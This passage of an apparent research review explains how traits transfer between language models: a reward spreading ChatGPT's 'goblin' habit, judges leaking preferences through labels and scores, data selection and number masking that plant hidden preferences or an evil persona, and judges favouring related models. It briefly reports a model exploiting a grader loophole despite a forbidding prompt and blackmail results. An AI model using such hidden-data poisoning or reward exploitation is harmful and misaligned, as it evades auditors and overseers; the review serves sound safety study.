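However, number lists may be an unusually hard case. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions a conjecture that number lists fail to carry traits between different models because the models represent number sequences differently. Prose could be easier, since Madl's experiments showed that models from separate pretraining runs arrange words similarly. Conmy's teachers wrote whole answers in prose.

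More data can also make a faint signal detectable. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, prompted a Qwen teacher to identify as one of five models, such as GPT or Claude. They then had it generate data for an unrelated task, excluding all the models' names, and trained a Gemma student on that data. The student came to rank the assigned identity first in all five cases, but needed between 20,000 and 100,000 examples. Preferences for animals and plants also grew with more data, though they were weaker and noisier than when teacher and student were copies of the same model. Dong and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between teacher and student is not a reliable safeguard.

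A hidden signal could therefore have contributed to Conmy's results, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the blackmail, because replacing only 4% of Gemma's answers removed most of the effect. The evidence is weaker for low mood. Conmy has not found a small set of prompts that matters there, so faint emotion, an inferred character and a hidden signal all remain possible explanations.

The amount of data also matters when a test finds no transfer. Dong and colleagues found that, even when teacher and student were copies of one model, only 2 of 16 animal preferences stood out from every alternative after training on 1,000 examples, compared with 14 after 40,000. CTGT's student trained on fewer than 1,000 examples.

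## OpenAI's goblins: a verbal habit that spread across model releases

Google DeepMind and Conmy chose which teacher's answers each student would train on. OpenAI ran into a similar problem by accident. Over several releases, ChatGPT used goblins and gremlins in its metaphors more and more often before anyone knew why. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training and argues that text written by the company's own models then helped spread it.

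### From a few goblins to one reward

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and at the time it did not find the rise especially alarming.

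GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in March 2026. This time OpenAI broke down ChatGPT's traffic by "personality", a setting that lets users choose the chatbot's tone. In the system prompt for the Nerdy personality, OpenAI told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic.

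OpenAI suspected that the habit came from training models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare a model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. Even a small bonus can make a word much more common if the bonus recurs over many updates.

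A reward with no such tendency would favour the creature words in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 of 21). If the datasets were independent, a share at least that high would occur by chance about once in 75 tries with 21 datasets, and less often with more. The tendency is therefore probably real, though its size is unknown. Answers with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, so the reward could have favoured the playfulness and reinforced the goblins along with it.

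### How the habit outlived the Nerdy personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's use of creature words fell sharply. The company also removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

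OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to mention creatures. The model then mentions creatures more often in its rollouts, some of those rollouts become supervised fine-tuning data, and training on that data strengthens the habit further.

Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1 answer in 1,000, and a reward for playfulness raises that to 4. If developers use its answers as SFT data for the next model, that model may begin reinforcement learning at around 4 in 1,000. The same reward might then raise the rate to 16. If developers removed the reward before that stage, the rate would probably stay near 4 unless another part of training lowered it.

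OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It then identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Finding the cause could not undo training already done. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist quoted in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026), says companies commit a whole data centre to a training run for months and have little influence over it once it starts. A fault introduced at the start may not be noticed until months later. He blames the pressure to release models quickly, with too little time and capacity to test them.

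OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Willison (2026) posted the wording on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction bans mentions of a list of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* calls this a band-aid that doesn't fix the root cause. That is fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the goblins back. The changes to the reward and the data address the cause, but only for later models.

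It is hard to tell from outside how well they worked. Google DeepMind found that deleting examples often fails to remove a trait. A filter should still work better against a few specific words than against a readiness to blackmail. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes that in September OpenAI published goals and selected examples for the writing style of its GPT-6 models, but no overall rate of verbal tics.

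### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured the rise in creature words, their concentration in Nerdy and the reward's higher scores from its own records, but it inferred the spread from Nerdy to everything else. It tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. It says the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. But another cause, such as a second reward or a batch of playful SFT data, could have caused both increases. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have settled the question, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

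The figures from ChatGPT's users also look quite different from the ones OpenAI tracked in training. OpenAI's chart shows that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky and 265% in Friendly, but by only 64% in the default. They fell in Efficient and Professional. The two sets may be compatible, since users' requests differ from training tasks and the tracking may have covered only part of the training. But OpenAI doesn't reconcile them, and the chart alone would suggest that the habit stayed mostly with the playful personalities.

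The account of GPT-5.5 has a similar gap. The SFT data contained many creature words, so the loop could have operated, but we can't tell how much of the increase came from it. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the data contained the words, which model wrote those examples, or whether it wrote them under the Nerdy prompt. The prompt could matter a great deal, because copying a model's ordinary answers should pass on its ordinary rate of goblin mentions, whereas using Nerdy answers as examples for everyday chat would raise the rate even without a reward. GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the Nerdy reward itself, because its training began before anyone suspected that the reward was spreading the habit. The published facts are consistent with either route or both.

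Without the name of the model that wrote the rollouts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how closely the teacher and student were related. That probably matters little here, because the word appeared in the text and any student could copy it.

Some critics think OpenAI's account starts too late. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blogger who searched old chats, found goblins and gremlins as far back as GPT-4o, and suspects that Tumblr, where users call themselves goblins, influenced the model. OpenAI reportedly made a deal in 2024 to train on Tumblr's text. OpenAI accepts that the habit may predate GPT-5.1, but argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, answers that this argument is "not enough", because internet culture can supply the vocabulary that a reward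 then amplifies. This seems right, and it is largely compatible with OpenAI's explanation. A reward can only favour goblins if the model already mentions them occasionally, and OpenAI never explains why it did.

### Testing whether a habit stays with one personality

Other researchers can test the inferred step, from one personality to all of them, on small models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* after reading OpenAI's account. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen and Llama models to say "goblin" in answers to all kinds of requests under one fixed system prompt, then tested the models under other system prompts. They measured the gap between how often the models said "goblin" under the training prompt and the average rate under the other prompts.

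How far the habit spread depended strongly on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a gap of 16.6 points. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. Across four behaviours and 15 prompts, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its usual one. On this evidence, a goblin habit trained under a distinctive character like Nerdy should have appeared mostly under that character.

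The gap depended on the model's earlier training. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued the goblin training under each of three other prompts. The average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of that drop was expected, because the first stage had already taught the habit outside those prompts, but the second stage then raised it about equally everywhere. If ChatGPT already mentioned goblins sometimes by default when the Nerdy reward took effect, the reward could have increased those mentions well beyond the Nerdy personality.

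These experiments used SFT to teach the goblin habit, while OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more readily. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding problems whose grader had a loophole. The model came to exploit the loophole in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade doing so.

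They also found a way to keep a habit from spreading to other prompts. During training, they penalised the model for any change in how it answered without a system prompt. Qwen's goblin rate under the other prompts then fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. A developer could use the same penalty to train one personality without changing the rest, and would not need to predict its quirks.

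### What outsiders could find, and what they could not

Anyone can search text for the word "goblin", whereas a preference carried by number lists leaves nothing in the text to look for. *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that OpenAI noticed the goblin habit only because it involved a single noun, and that most side effects of a reward, such as a shift in formatting or in how often a model uses its tools, will be harder to spot. The essay also claims that such effects are much more common than the known cases, which is plausible but a guess.

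A test can miss even an easily searchable verbal habit if its questions don't elicit it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of tests, run shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, in which five GPT models answered short questions. Asked ten times for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models hardly mentioned goblins. *Goblin Mode* took this as evidence against a cause in training feedback, but OpenAI identified training feedback as the cause.

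The questions tested whether the models would name a goblin, but the habit was to use goblins as metaphors, mostly in playful conversation. Ten samples are also too few to detect a rare habit. A model that mentions goblins in 1% of its answers has about a 90% chance of mentioning none in ten. One reader had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and then told it they liked the goblins, and they saw them in every other turn. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, had enough traffic to confirm the trend by plotting how often creature words appeared across GPT models.

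Outsiders could thus have established that the habit existed, and perhaps where it was strongest, but tracing it to its source took records that only OpenAI had:

| Finding | Evidence needed | Could an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Creature words became more common | Many answers from successive models | Yes, as Arena did |
| Nerdy used them most | The same prompts under each personality | Yes, while Nerdy was on offer |
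| Nerdy produced two thirds of all goblins | ChatGPT's traffic | No |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Training rollouts and their scores | No |
| The words rose with and without the Nerdy prompt | Samples taken during training | No |
| GPT-5.5's SFT data contained the words | The SFT data | No |

Earlier notice would have helped with the second row. OpenAI measured the first rise in November but didn't explain it publicly until late April, after people had found the instruction in Codex and, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, started talking about it. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company adopted a framework for publishing reports of misaligned behaviour sooner, even when it has not fully explained or fixed the behaviour. The framework might not cover a harmless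 verbal tic.

With each release, OpenAI could also have listed the rewards it used and the models whose rollouts it trained on. An outsider who saw goblin mentions surge under Nerdy in March could then have checked whether GPT-5.4 was trained with a Nerdy reward, and whether GPT-5.5's training data included answers from GPT-5.4 or earlier models with the habit. If it did, that would have been a good reason to test GPT-5.5 for goblins even though Nerdy was gone.

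The list would not have shown that the reward favoured goblins. An entry such as "Nerdy personality reward" records what the developers meant to encourage, and the developers did not know about the bias towards creatures. To discover it, an outsider would have had to submit pairs of similar answers, with and without the creature words, and compare their scores. OpenAI could have allowed this without releasing the reward or any training data, but someone would still have had to think of testing for goblins. A reward can also favour a trait that isn't tied to any particular word in the answers.

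## A judge's preference passed through labels and scores

The reward behind ChatGPT's goblins favoured a word that anyone could find in the answers. A judge might also pass on a preference through unrelated text, even when the student wrote all of it. Magistrali and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with labels that mark one answer as better than another, and Kim and Choi tested it in October with scores.

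### Labels on the student's own number lists

Magistrali and colleagues used two copies of Qwen2.5 7B. The student had no instructions about animals and wrote five continuations of each short list of numbers. The judge had a system prompt saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas. It did not write an opinion of the lists. The group instead calculated how much the animal prompt changed the probability that the judge gave to each list *c*:

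*Δs*(*c*) = log *p*(*c* | animal prompt) − log *p*(*c* | neutral prompt)

Of the five lists, the one with the highest *Δs* became the preferred answer, the one with the lowest became the rejected answer, and the other three were discarded. The student that wrote the lists had no preference for cats, but the judge selected the ones that happened to resemble a cat-lover's.

The group trained one student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO, and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. If the labels carry the preference, the two students' preferences should shift in opposite directions. The group tested this with a multiple-choice question about favourite animals, asked in many wordings. The figures below compare each student with a control student whose judge had no animal prompt.

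| Judge's animal | Judge's labels | Reversed labels | Gap | Gap after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

These figures are probably percentage points of probability, though Magistrali and colleagues give no unit. The labels passed on a preference for cats and lions, but almost none for pandas. The group suspects that the judge had a weaker preference for pandas to begin with, but did not test this. For comparison, students trained on lists written by a model with an animal preference gained 6.52 points for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas. So the labels worked about as well as the teacher's own lists for cats, much better for lions and much worse for pandas.

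In the second round, the trained students wrote new lists and the same judge labelled them. Under DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals, although according to the paper's abstract, traits strengthen over repeated rounds. When the group used SFT on the preferred lists alone, the gap grew from 1.22 to 1.92 for cats and from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions, but these effects were much smaller than DPO's in both rounds.

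One limitation is that commercial judges usually give their verdict in words. When Magistrali and colleagues asked the prompted judge to name the better of two lists, students trained on the cat judge's choices were less likely to pick cats than students trained on the reversed choices, in every version of the question. A judge fine-tuned to love its animal did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats. The evidence for transfer through labels therefore comes mainly from reading the judge's probabilities directly.

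### How a small preference changes a group of scores

Subtracting the neutral probability isolates the effect of the animal prompt. A developer would have no reason to subtract it, because the developer wants the judge's ordinary rating of an answer. Kim and Choi kept the whole score and trained their students with GRPO, in which the student learns only from its own attempts and a single number for each.

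The students were a Llama and a Qwen model, each with between one and two billion weights. Each wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers, and a rule rejected any list containing the name of either animal under test. The judge was a copy of the student model, either prompted or fine-tuned to love one animal. It scored each list by the log probability it assigned to that list. This method is more like on-policy distillation than a written mark out of five, except that the student gets one number for the whole list.

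The student writes eight lists for each prompt, and GRPO standardises their scores *r* into advantages *A*:

*A* = (*r* − average of the eight scores) ÷ (standard deviation of the eight scores)

Suppose an elephant-loving judge and a tiger-loving judge agree on six of the eight lists and differ slightly on the other two:

| List | Elephant judge's score | Advantage | Tiger judge's score | Advantage |
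|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24.0 | +1.5 | −24.0 | +1.5 |
| 2 | −26.0 | +1.0 | −26.0 | +1.0 |
| 3 | −28.0 | +0.5 | −28.0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −29.6 | +0.1 | −30.4 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −30.4 | −0.1 | −29.6 | +0.1 |
| 6 | −32.0 | −0.5 | −32.0 | −0.5 |
| 7 | −34.0 | −1.0 | −34.0 | −1.0 |
| 8 | −36.0 | −1.5 | −36.0 | −1.5 |

Training with the elephant judge makes list 4 slightly more probable and list 5 slightly less, and training with the tiger judge does the opposite. Anyone comparing their scores would still think the judges had nearly the same taste, because both sets average −30, with a standard deviation of about 4.

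Standardising makes the preference matter more when the eight attempts are alike. Suppose the differences that both judges agree on were a tenth as large, while lists 4 and 5 still scored 0.4 above and below the average. The standard deviation would fall to about 0.45, and the two lists' advantages would grow in size from 0.1 to nearly 0.9.

The order of the scores seems to be enough to transfer the preference. In two experiments, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores with a fixed value for each rank, from first to eighth, and found no clear change in transfer.

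### Four stages between a score and an answer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and a preference can get lost at any of them.

In the first stage, which they call emission, the judge's preference has to change how it scores the student's lists. To measure this, they checked whether judges with different animals disagreed more than judges with the same animal but different random seeds or prompts. This was so in 45 of the 46 usable experiments. An elephant judge tended to favour invented words that shared letters with "elephant". With numbers, each animal prompt made the judge favour larger or smaller ones, for no reason connected with the animal. Changing "You love" to "You hate" left most of these number preferences in place, so they depend more on the animal's name than on the attitude towards it. Similarly, students of cat-hating teachers often came to name cats as their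 favourite animal.

Absorption depends on the student. Making a list more probable also slightly changes the student's preference for elephants over tigers, by an amount Kim and Choi call *k*. Absorption is the correlation between *k* and the difference between the two judges' advantages. In the table, the elephant judge favours list 4 over list 5, so it pushes the student towards elephants if list 4 has the higher *k* and towards tigers if list 5 does.

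Transfer is what has built up after 80 updates. To measure it, Kim and Choi calculate the student's preference margin *B*, which is the log probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 unfinished sentences about favourites. They train two students from the same starting weights, one with each judge, and take half the difference between the changes in their margins:

*S* = ½ × [change in *B* with the elephant judge − change in *B* with the tiger judge]

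Comparing two students is necessary because training moves the margin for other reasons too. In one experiment with a Llama student and number lists, the sloth judge's students moved towards lemurs by 0.59 on average, and the lemur judge's students by 0.77. Kim and Choi count this as transfer, with *S* at about 0.09, because the sloth judge's students moved less towards lemurs than the lemur judge's students did. But someone who compared only the sloth judge's students with the original model would have concluded that training had shifted them away from sloths.

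The last stage is a change in behaviour, or what the student says when someone asks it a question. A higher probability for a name inside a prepared sentence doesn't guarantee this change.

### Small shifts and few changed answers

Two students, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals gave 48 experiments. Kim and Choi dropped two before using any judge because the student wrote too few valid lists. They repeated each of the others with 8 to 28 pairs of students. They established transfer in 17 experiments at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one positive result in twenty is expected to be due to chance. Another missed that threshold, at 5.6%. In all 18, the students moved in the judge's direction. Six of these 18 experiments used only numbers.

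An experiment outside the 18 may still have had an effect too small to detect, since results varied widely between runs with the same settings. Kim and Choi added runs to 35 of the experiments. In the added runs alone, 11 of the 35 still met their criterion, all in the judge's direction, so lucky early runs are unlikely to explain the whole result.

One of the strongest results involved some visible clues. When the Qwen student wrote invented words for a judge that loved slugs or warblers, between 13% and 18% of its early lists contained words such as "squishy" or "slithery". The slug judge favoured these words, and the rule against animal names did not exclude them. Kim and Choi estimate that they account for about a sixth of the relevant signal during training. The other 17 results remain if this experiment is excluded.

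The shifts were small. The average *S* among the 18 was 0.035, so the odds of one animal's name over the other differed between the two students by a factor of about 1.07 (*e*^(2 × 0.035)). If one student gave the two names equal probability, the other would split them roughly 51.7% to 48.3%. Longer training may not enlarge the effect. When Kim and Choi ran one experiment for 160 updates, *S* peaked at 0.100 near update 48 and fell to 0.018 by the end.

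To check that the judges' preferences caused the shifts, the researchers scored every list with both judges and split the score into the part the judges shared and the part on which they differed. Training on the shared part alone removed the transfer in both experiments where the researchers tried it, with *S* falling from 0.073 to −0.034 in one and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. The students still changed about as much overall and wrote valid lists as often. This confirms that the paired design doesn't produce a difference by itself, but it isn't surprising, because both students in a pair were training on the same reward. Doubling the part on which the judges differed was a more demanding test. *S* rose to 0.118 in one experiment and fell to 0.045 in the other, and neither change was clear enough to rule out chance.

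Sampled answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi tested them in twelve experiments and found shifts toward the judge's preference in two, of about 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and one came from an experiment where they had not established transfer. In a third experiment, the answers shifted slightly away from the judge's preference.

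Part of the reason is that a model stores several written forms of each name. A direct answer usually begins with a capital letter, as in "Warbler". In one of the two experiments where the answers changed, the shift reached the capitalised form. The sloth and lemur experiment with the same student and number lists had about twice as much transfer, but neither the capitalised form nor the answers changed.

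Some common safeguards would not remove the effect. Kim and Choi's training already penalised moving far from the original model, but transfer needed very little movement. Subtracting the original model's score for each list roughly halved the estimated transfer in the one experiment where they tried it, but *S* was still positive in all eight pairs. An auditor who compared the judges' scores overall would mostly see agreement, because the part of the scores that the judges shared was ten to a hundred times larger than the part that carried the preference.

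### Judges that like rude, harsh or persuasive answers

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits a developer might worry about. For example, they told one judge that it loved being rude and the other that it loved being polite. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the twelve experiments used 40 pairs of students, and the table gives the results after 80 updates.

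| The judge's preference | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude over polite | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Against the judge |
| Harsh over gentle | Not detected | Not detected | With the judge | With the judge |
| Persuasive over neutral | Not detected | With the judge | With the judge | Against the judge |

Six of the twelve showed transfer at the end, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. When the Qwen student wrote words for the "rude" judge, the judge's effect was clear midway through training but had faded by the last update. When the same student wrote numbers for the "persuasive" judge, it first moved towards the judge's preference and later reversed. Lists that push the student in one direction can push it in the opposite direction after training has changed its weights.

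The measurements do not always agree. With the "rude" judge and number lists, the Qwen student's preference margin moved towards politeness, while its scores on questions about its own manner moved towards rudeness. Those questions measure how the student describes itself, not how it treats users. Even on these, the choice implied by the student's scores moved towards the judge's preference in only three experiments, by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi call this a safety risk. That is reasonable as a warning about the mechanism, but nobody has yet produced a noticeably rude student this way.

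They also suggest checking a judge before training by measuring emission and absorption for a list of unwanted traits. The three experiments with the weakest absorption showed no transfer, and the other nine all began moving in the direction the check predicted. By the end of training, however, absorption correlated only weakly with the result, at 0.14. In the animal experiments, a classifier based on absorption correctly predicted whether transfer would be established 57% of the time, while always guessing "no" would have been right 61% of the time. The check also requires the student's weights, and someone has to name the trait first.

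### When the judge is a different model

The result most relevant to an auditor came from changing the judge. Kim and Choi repeated all 46 experiments with the Qwen model judging the Llama student and the Llama model judging the Qwen student, and did not establish transfer in any. They then repeated eight experiments that had shown transfer with larger judges, a Llama and a Qwen model with eight billion weights each. None of the 16 combinations showed transfer, even when the larger judge came from the student's own family. On the same runs, the average *S* was 0.041 with the student's own model as judge, −0.007 with the larger judge from the same family and 0.012 with the larger judge from the other family.

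The new judges had the preference, and it changed their scores about as much as before, but they favoured different lists. Kim and Choi compared how two judges' animal preferences affected the scores of the same lists, and the correlation between the student's own model and any other was at most 0.12. The new judges therefore rarely favoured the lists that would influence this particular student. What the judges shared was mostly a response to spelling, since every judge favoured invented words that resembled its animal's name, and number lists contained no such resemblance.

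These results do not prove that an unrelated judge is harmless. Each comparison used eight pairs of students, while all 18 of the original positive results used at least 16 pairs. Averaged over all 46 experiments, *S* was 0.002 with the other family's judge and 0.016 with the student's own model as judge. The uncertainty range for the first figure is −0.001 to 0.005, so transfer as strong as before is very unlikely, but a weaker effect remains possible. The 16 combinations with larger judges are a small sample.

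Sharing a model did not guarantee transfer either. Kim and Choi fine-tuned eight copies of the Llama judge for each animal, changing only the random seed. In the elephant and tiger experiment with numbers, one pair of judges gave an *S* of 0.092 and another gave −0.093. The average over all the copies was close to zero. How a judge acquired its preference also mattered. When the fine-tuning examples mentioned both animals in the same words and reversed only which one the judge preferred, the new judges learned the preference but did not reproduce the positive transfer seen earlier in any of three experiments. So an auditor who knows a judge's base model and its favourite animal still can't tell in which direction it will shift the student.

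### Choosing from answers that already exist

Passing traits through labels on ordinary conversations seems to depend much less on a shared model. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called logit-linear selection, which uses a model only to determine which pairs of answers stay in the dataset. The model doesn't write the answers or change which one in a pair is marked as better.

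The method gives the model a system prompt *s* that describes a behaviour, such as replying in Spanish. For each prompt *p* and answer *r*, it calculates how much *s* raises the answer's log probability:

*Δ*(*p*, *r*) = log *p*(*r* | *s*, *p*) − log *p*(*r* | *p*)

It then subtracts this value for the rejected answer from the value for the preferred one, and keeps the pairs with the largest differences. The formula is almost the same as Magistrali and colleagues', but it ranks whole pairs from an existing collection. In Aden-Ali and colleagues' example, the original collection contained no Spanish, but a student trained on the selected pairs replied in Spanish. They also produced preferences for animals and the persona of an evil ruler.

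Their explanation is that almost every example has a slight positive or negative connection with almost every behaviour. Suppose each of 100,000 pairs pushes a student towards or away from Spanish by 0.01, at random. The pushes nearly cancel, leaving a total of around 3 in one direction or the other. If a filter keeps only the 50,000 pairs that push towards Spanish, the total is 500, even though nobody reading a single pair would notice anything odd.

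Aden-Ali and colleagues report that these effects carry over between model families. Hu and colleagues, who used logit-linear selection to choose their sycophantic and evil preference pairs, found the same. This appears to contradict Kim and Choi, but the experiments differ in at least two ways. Kim and Choi used meaningless lists, which may carry traits between models less easily than ordinary conversations do. Logit-linear selection also searches a large collection for the pairs that best fit one behaviour, so it selects for that behaviour far more strongly than a judge with an incidental preference choosing among eight attempts. Nobody has yet varied these conditions separately, so it's unclear how much each matters. For now, an unrelated judge looks like better protection when the student writes meaningless lists than when it trains on real conversations.

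### Random numbers with no teacher

Selection can shift a preference even when no model wrote or judged the data. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used Python to fill nearly 20,000 answers with random whole numbers between 0 and 999. They trained a small Llama student on all the answers, then estimated how learning to predict each number would affect the student's answer when asked its favourite animal.

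The estimate compares two gradients, which describe how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. One is for predicting the number, and the other is for answering "elephant" rather than another animal. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning the number should also make "elephant" more likely. Long and Paulo used the estimate to rank the numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model with some of them masked. A masked number stays in the text, but the student isn't trained to predict it.

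The untrained model named elephants in 17% of its answers. After Long and Paulo masked the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants, the new student named elephants in 80% of its answers. Masking the 27% that pushed hardest *towards* elephants brought the figure close to zero, while masking numbers at random left it near where it started. The same method raised cats from 2% to 54%. Animals that the model rarely chose, such as snakes and dragons, reached only 6% to 8%.

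Long and Paulo divided the ranking into tenths and masked one tenth at a time. The share of elephant answers rose steadily from 1% to 50% as they moved from the numbers that counted most towards elephants to those that counted most against them, so a handful of special numbers did not cause the effect.

The researchers used LoRA. They describe the work as preliminary and don't know why the method succeeds. It worked much less well when they ranked the numbers using the original model instead of one already trained on them. With that ranking, masking the numbers that reduced the preference for elephants raised the figure only to between 25% and 28%.

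Naming the teacher is less useful here than in any of the other experiments, because a record of who wrote the data would list only a random number generator. The record would also have to include the masking. However, the numbers that work best differ between models, even between models trained by the same recipe with a different random seed or data order. Someone who wanted to plant a preference this way would therefore need access to the student or a very close copy, and an ordinary filter would be unlikely to pick the right numbers by accident.

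## Judges that favour models related to them

Developers also use judges to grade finished models, and on many leaderboards a judge picks the better of two answers. A biased judge would distort those results even if it played no part in training. Researchers already knew that judges tend to prefer their own answers, a bias called self-preference. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a less obvious case, where the judge grades a student trained on answers written by the judge or a related model.

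In this case the judge reads new text from a student that has picked up the teacher's way of writing, rather than text the judge wrote itself. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias preference leakage and tested three relations between teacher and judge. The two may be the same model, one may derive from the other (by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs), or they may belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

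### Two judges, two students

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of Mistral 7B on each teacher's answers, then did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from base versions of both models, which reduced the chance that the students had already learned another chatbot's style. The students then answered questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three teachers judged the answers in pairs.

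Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the share of comparisons that teacher *i*'s student wins when teacher *j* is the judge. The leakage score *L* compares each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under both judges:

*A*(*i*, *j*) = ½ × [*W*(*i*, *i*) + *W*(*i*, *j*)]

*L*(*i*, *j*) = ½ × {[*W*(*i*, *i*) − *A*(*i*, *j*)] ÷ *A*(*i*, *j*) + [*W*(*j*, *j*) − *A*(*j*, *i*)] ÷ *A*(*j*, *i*)}

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged, but in only 36.8% when Gemini judged. The first figure is 19.9% higher than the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% of comparisons under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, so its win rate under its own teacher was 16.9% higher than its average. The leakage score, which is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, is 18.4%. Each student won when its own teacher judged, so a ranking from only one of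 these judges would have depended on which one was used.

The score doesn't show which judge is biased, because the same 18.3-point disagreement appears in both halves of the formula. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Relative to their votes, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

Across both benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero with both groups of students. Li and colleagues suspect that a teacher with a distinctive style gives its students more to copy. If so, two teachers that write alike would show little leakage even when each judges its own student.

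### Closer relatives and more of their text

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Judge's relation to the teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, then given the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers, then given different prompts | 22.3% |
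| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote the training data for another Mistral model, which GPT-4o then judged. The bias barely weakened over the extra generation. A record that named only the last student's direct teacher would have listed a Mistral model and omitted the link to GPT-4o.

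The score also depended on the training method. When the teachers only chose between two answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. When the students saw four of a teacher's answers in the prompt, without training, the score was −2.7%. Li and colleagues also replaced part of the SFT data with text written by people or by a mixture of other models. Leakage grew with the share of data that came from the teacher, and they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

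The judges did not seem able to recognise their own students' answers. When asked whether their student had written an answer, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as guessing. But a small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the answers do carry recognisable traces of the teachers.

Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the formatting had almost as much effect. Rewriting may also give both students some of the rewriter's habits, so this test can't cleanly separate the effects of style and formatting. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, where judging depends less on taste.

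### Favouritism or better answers

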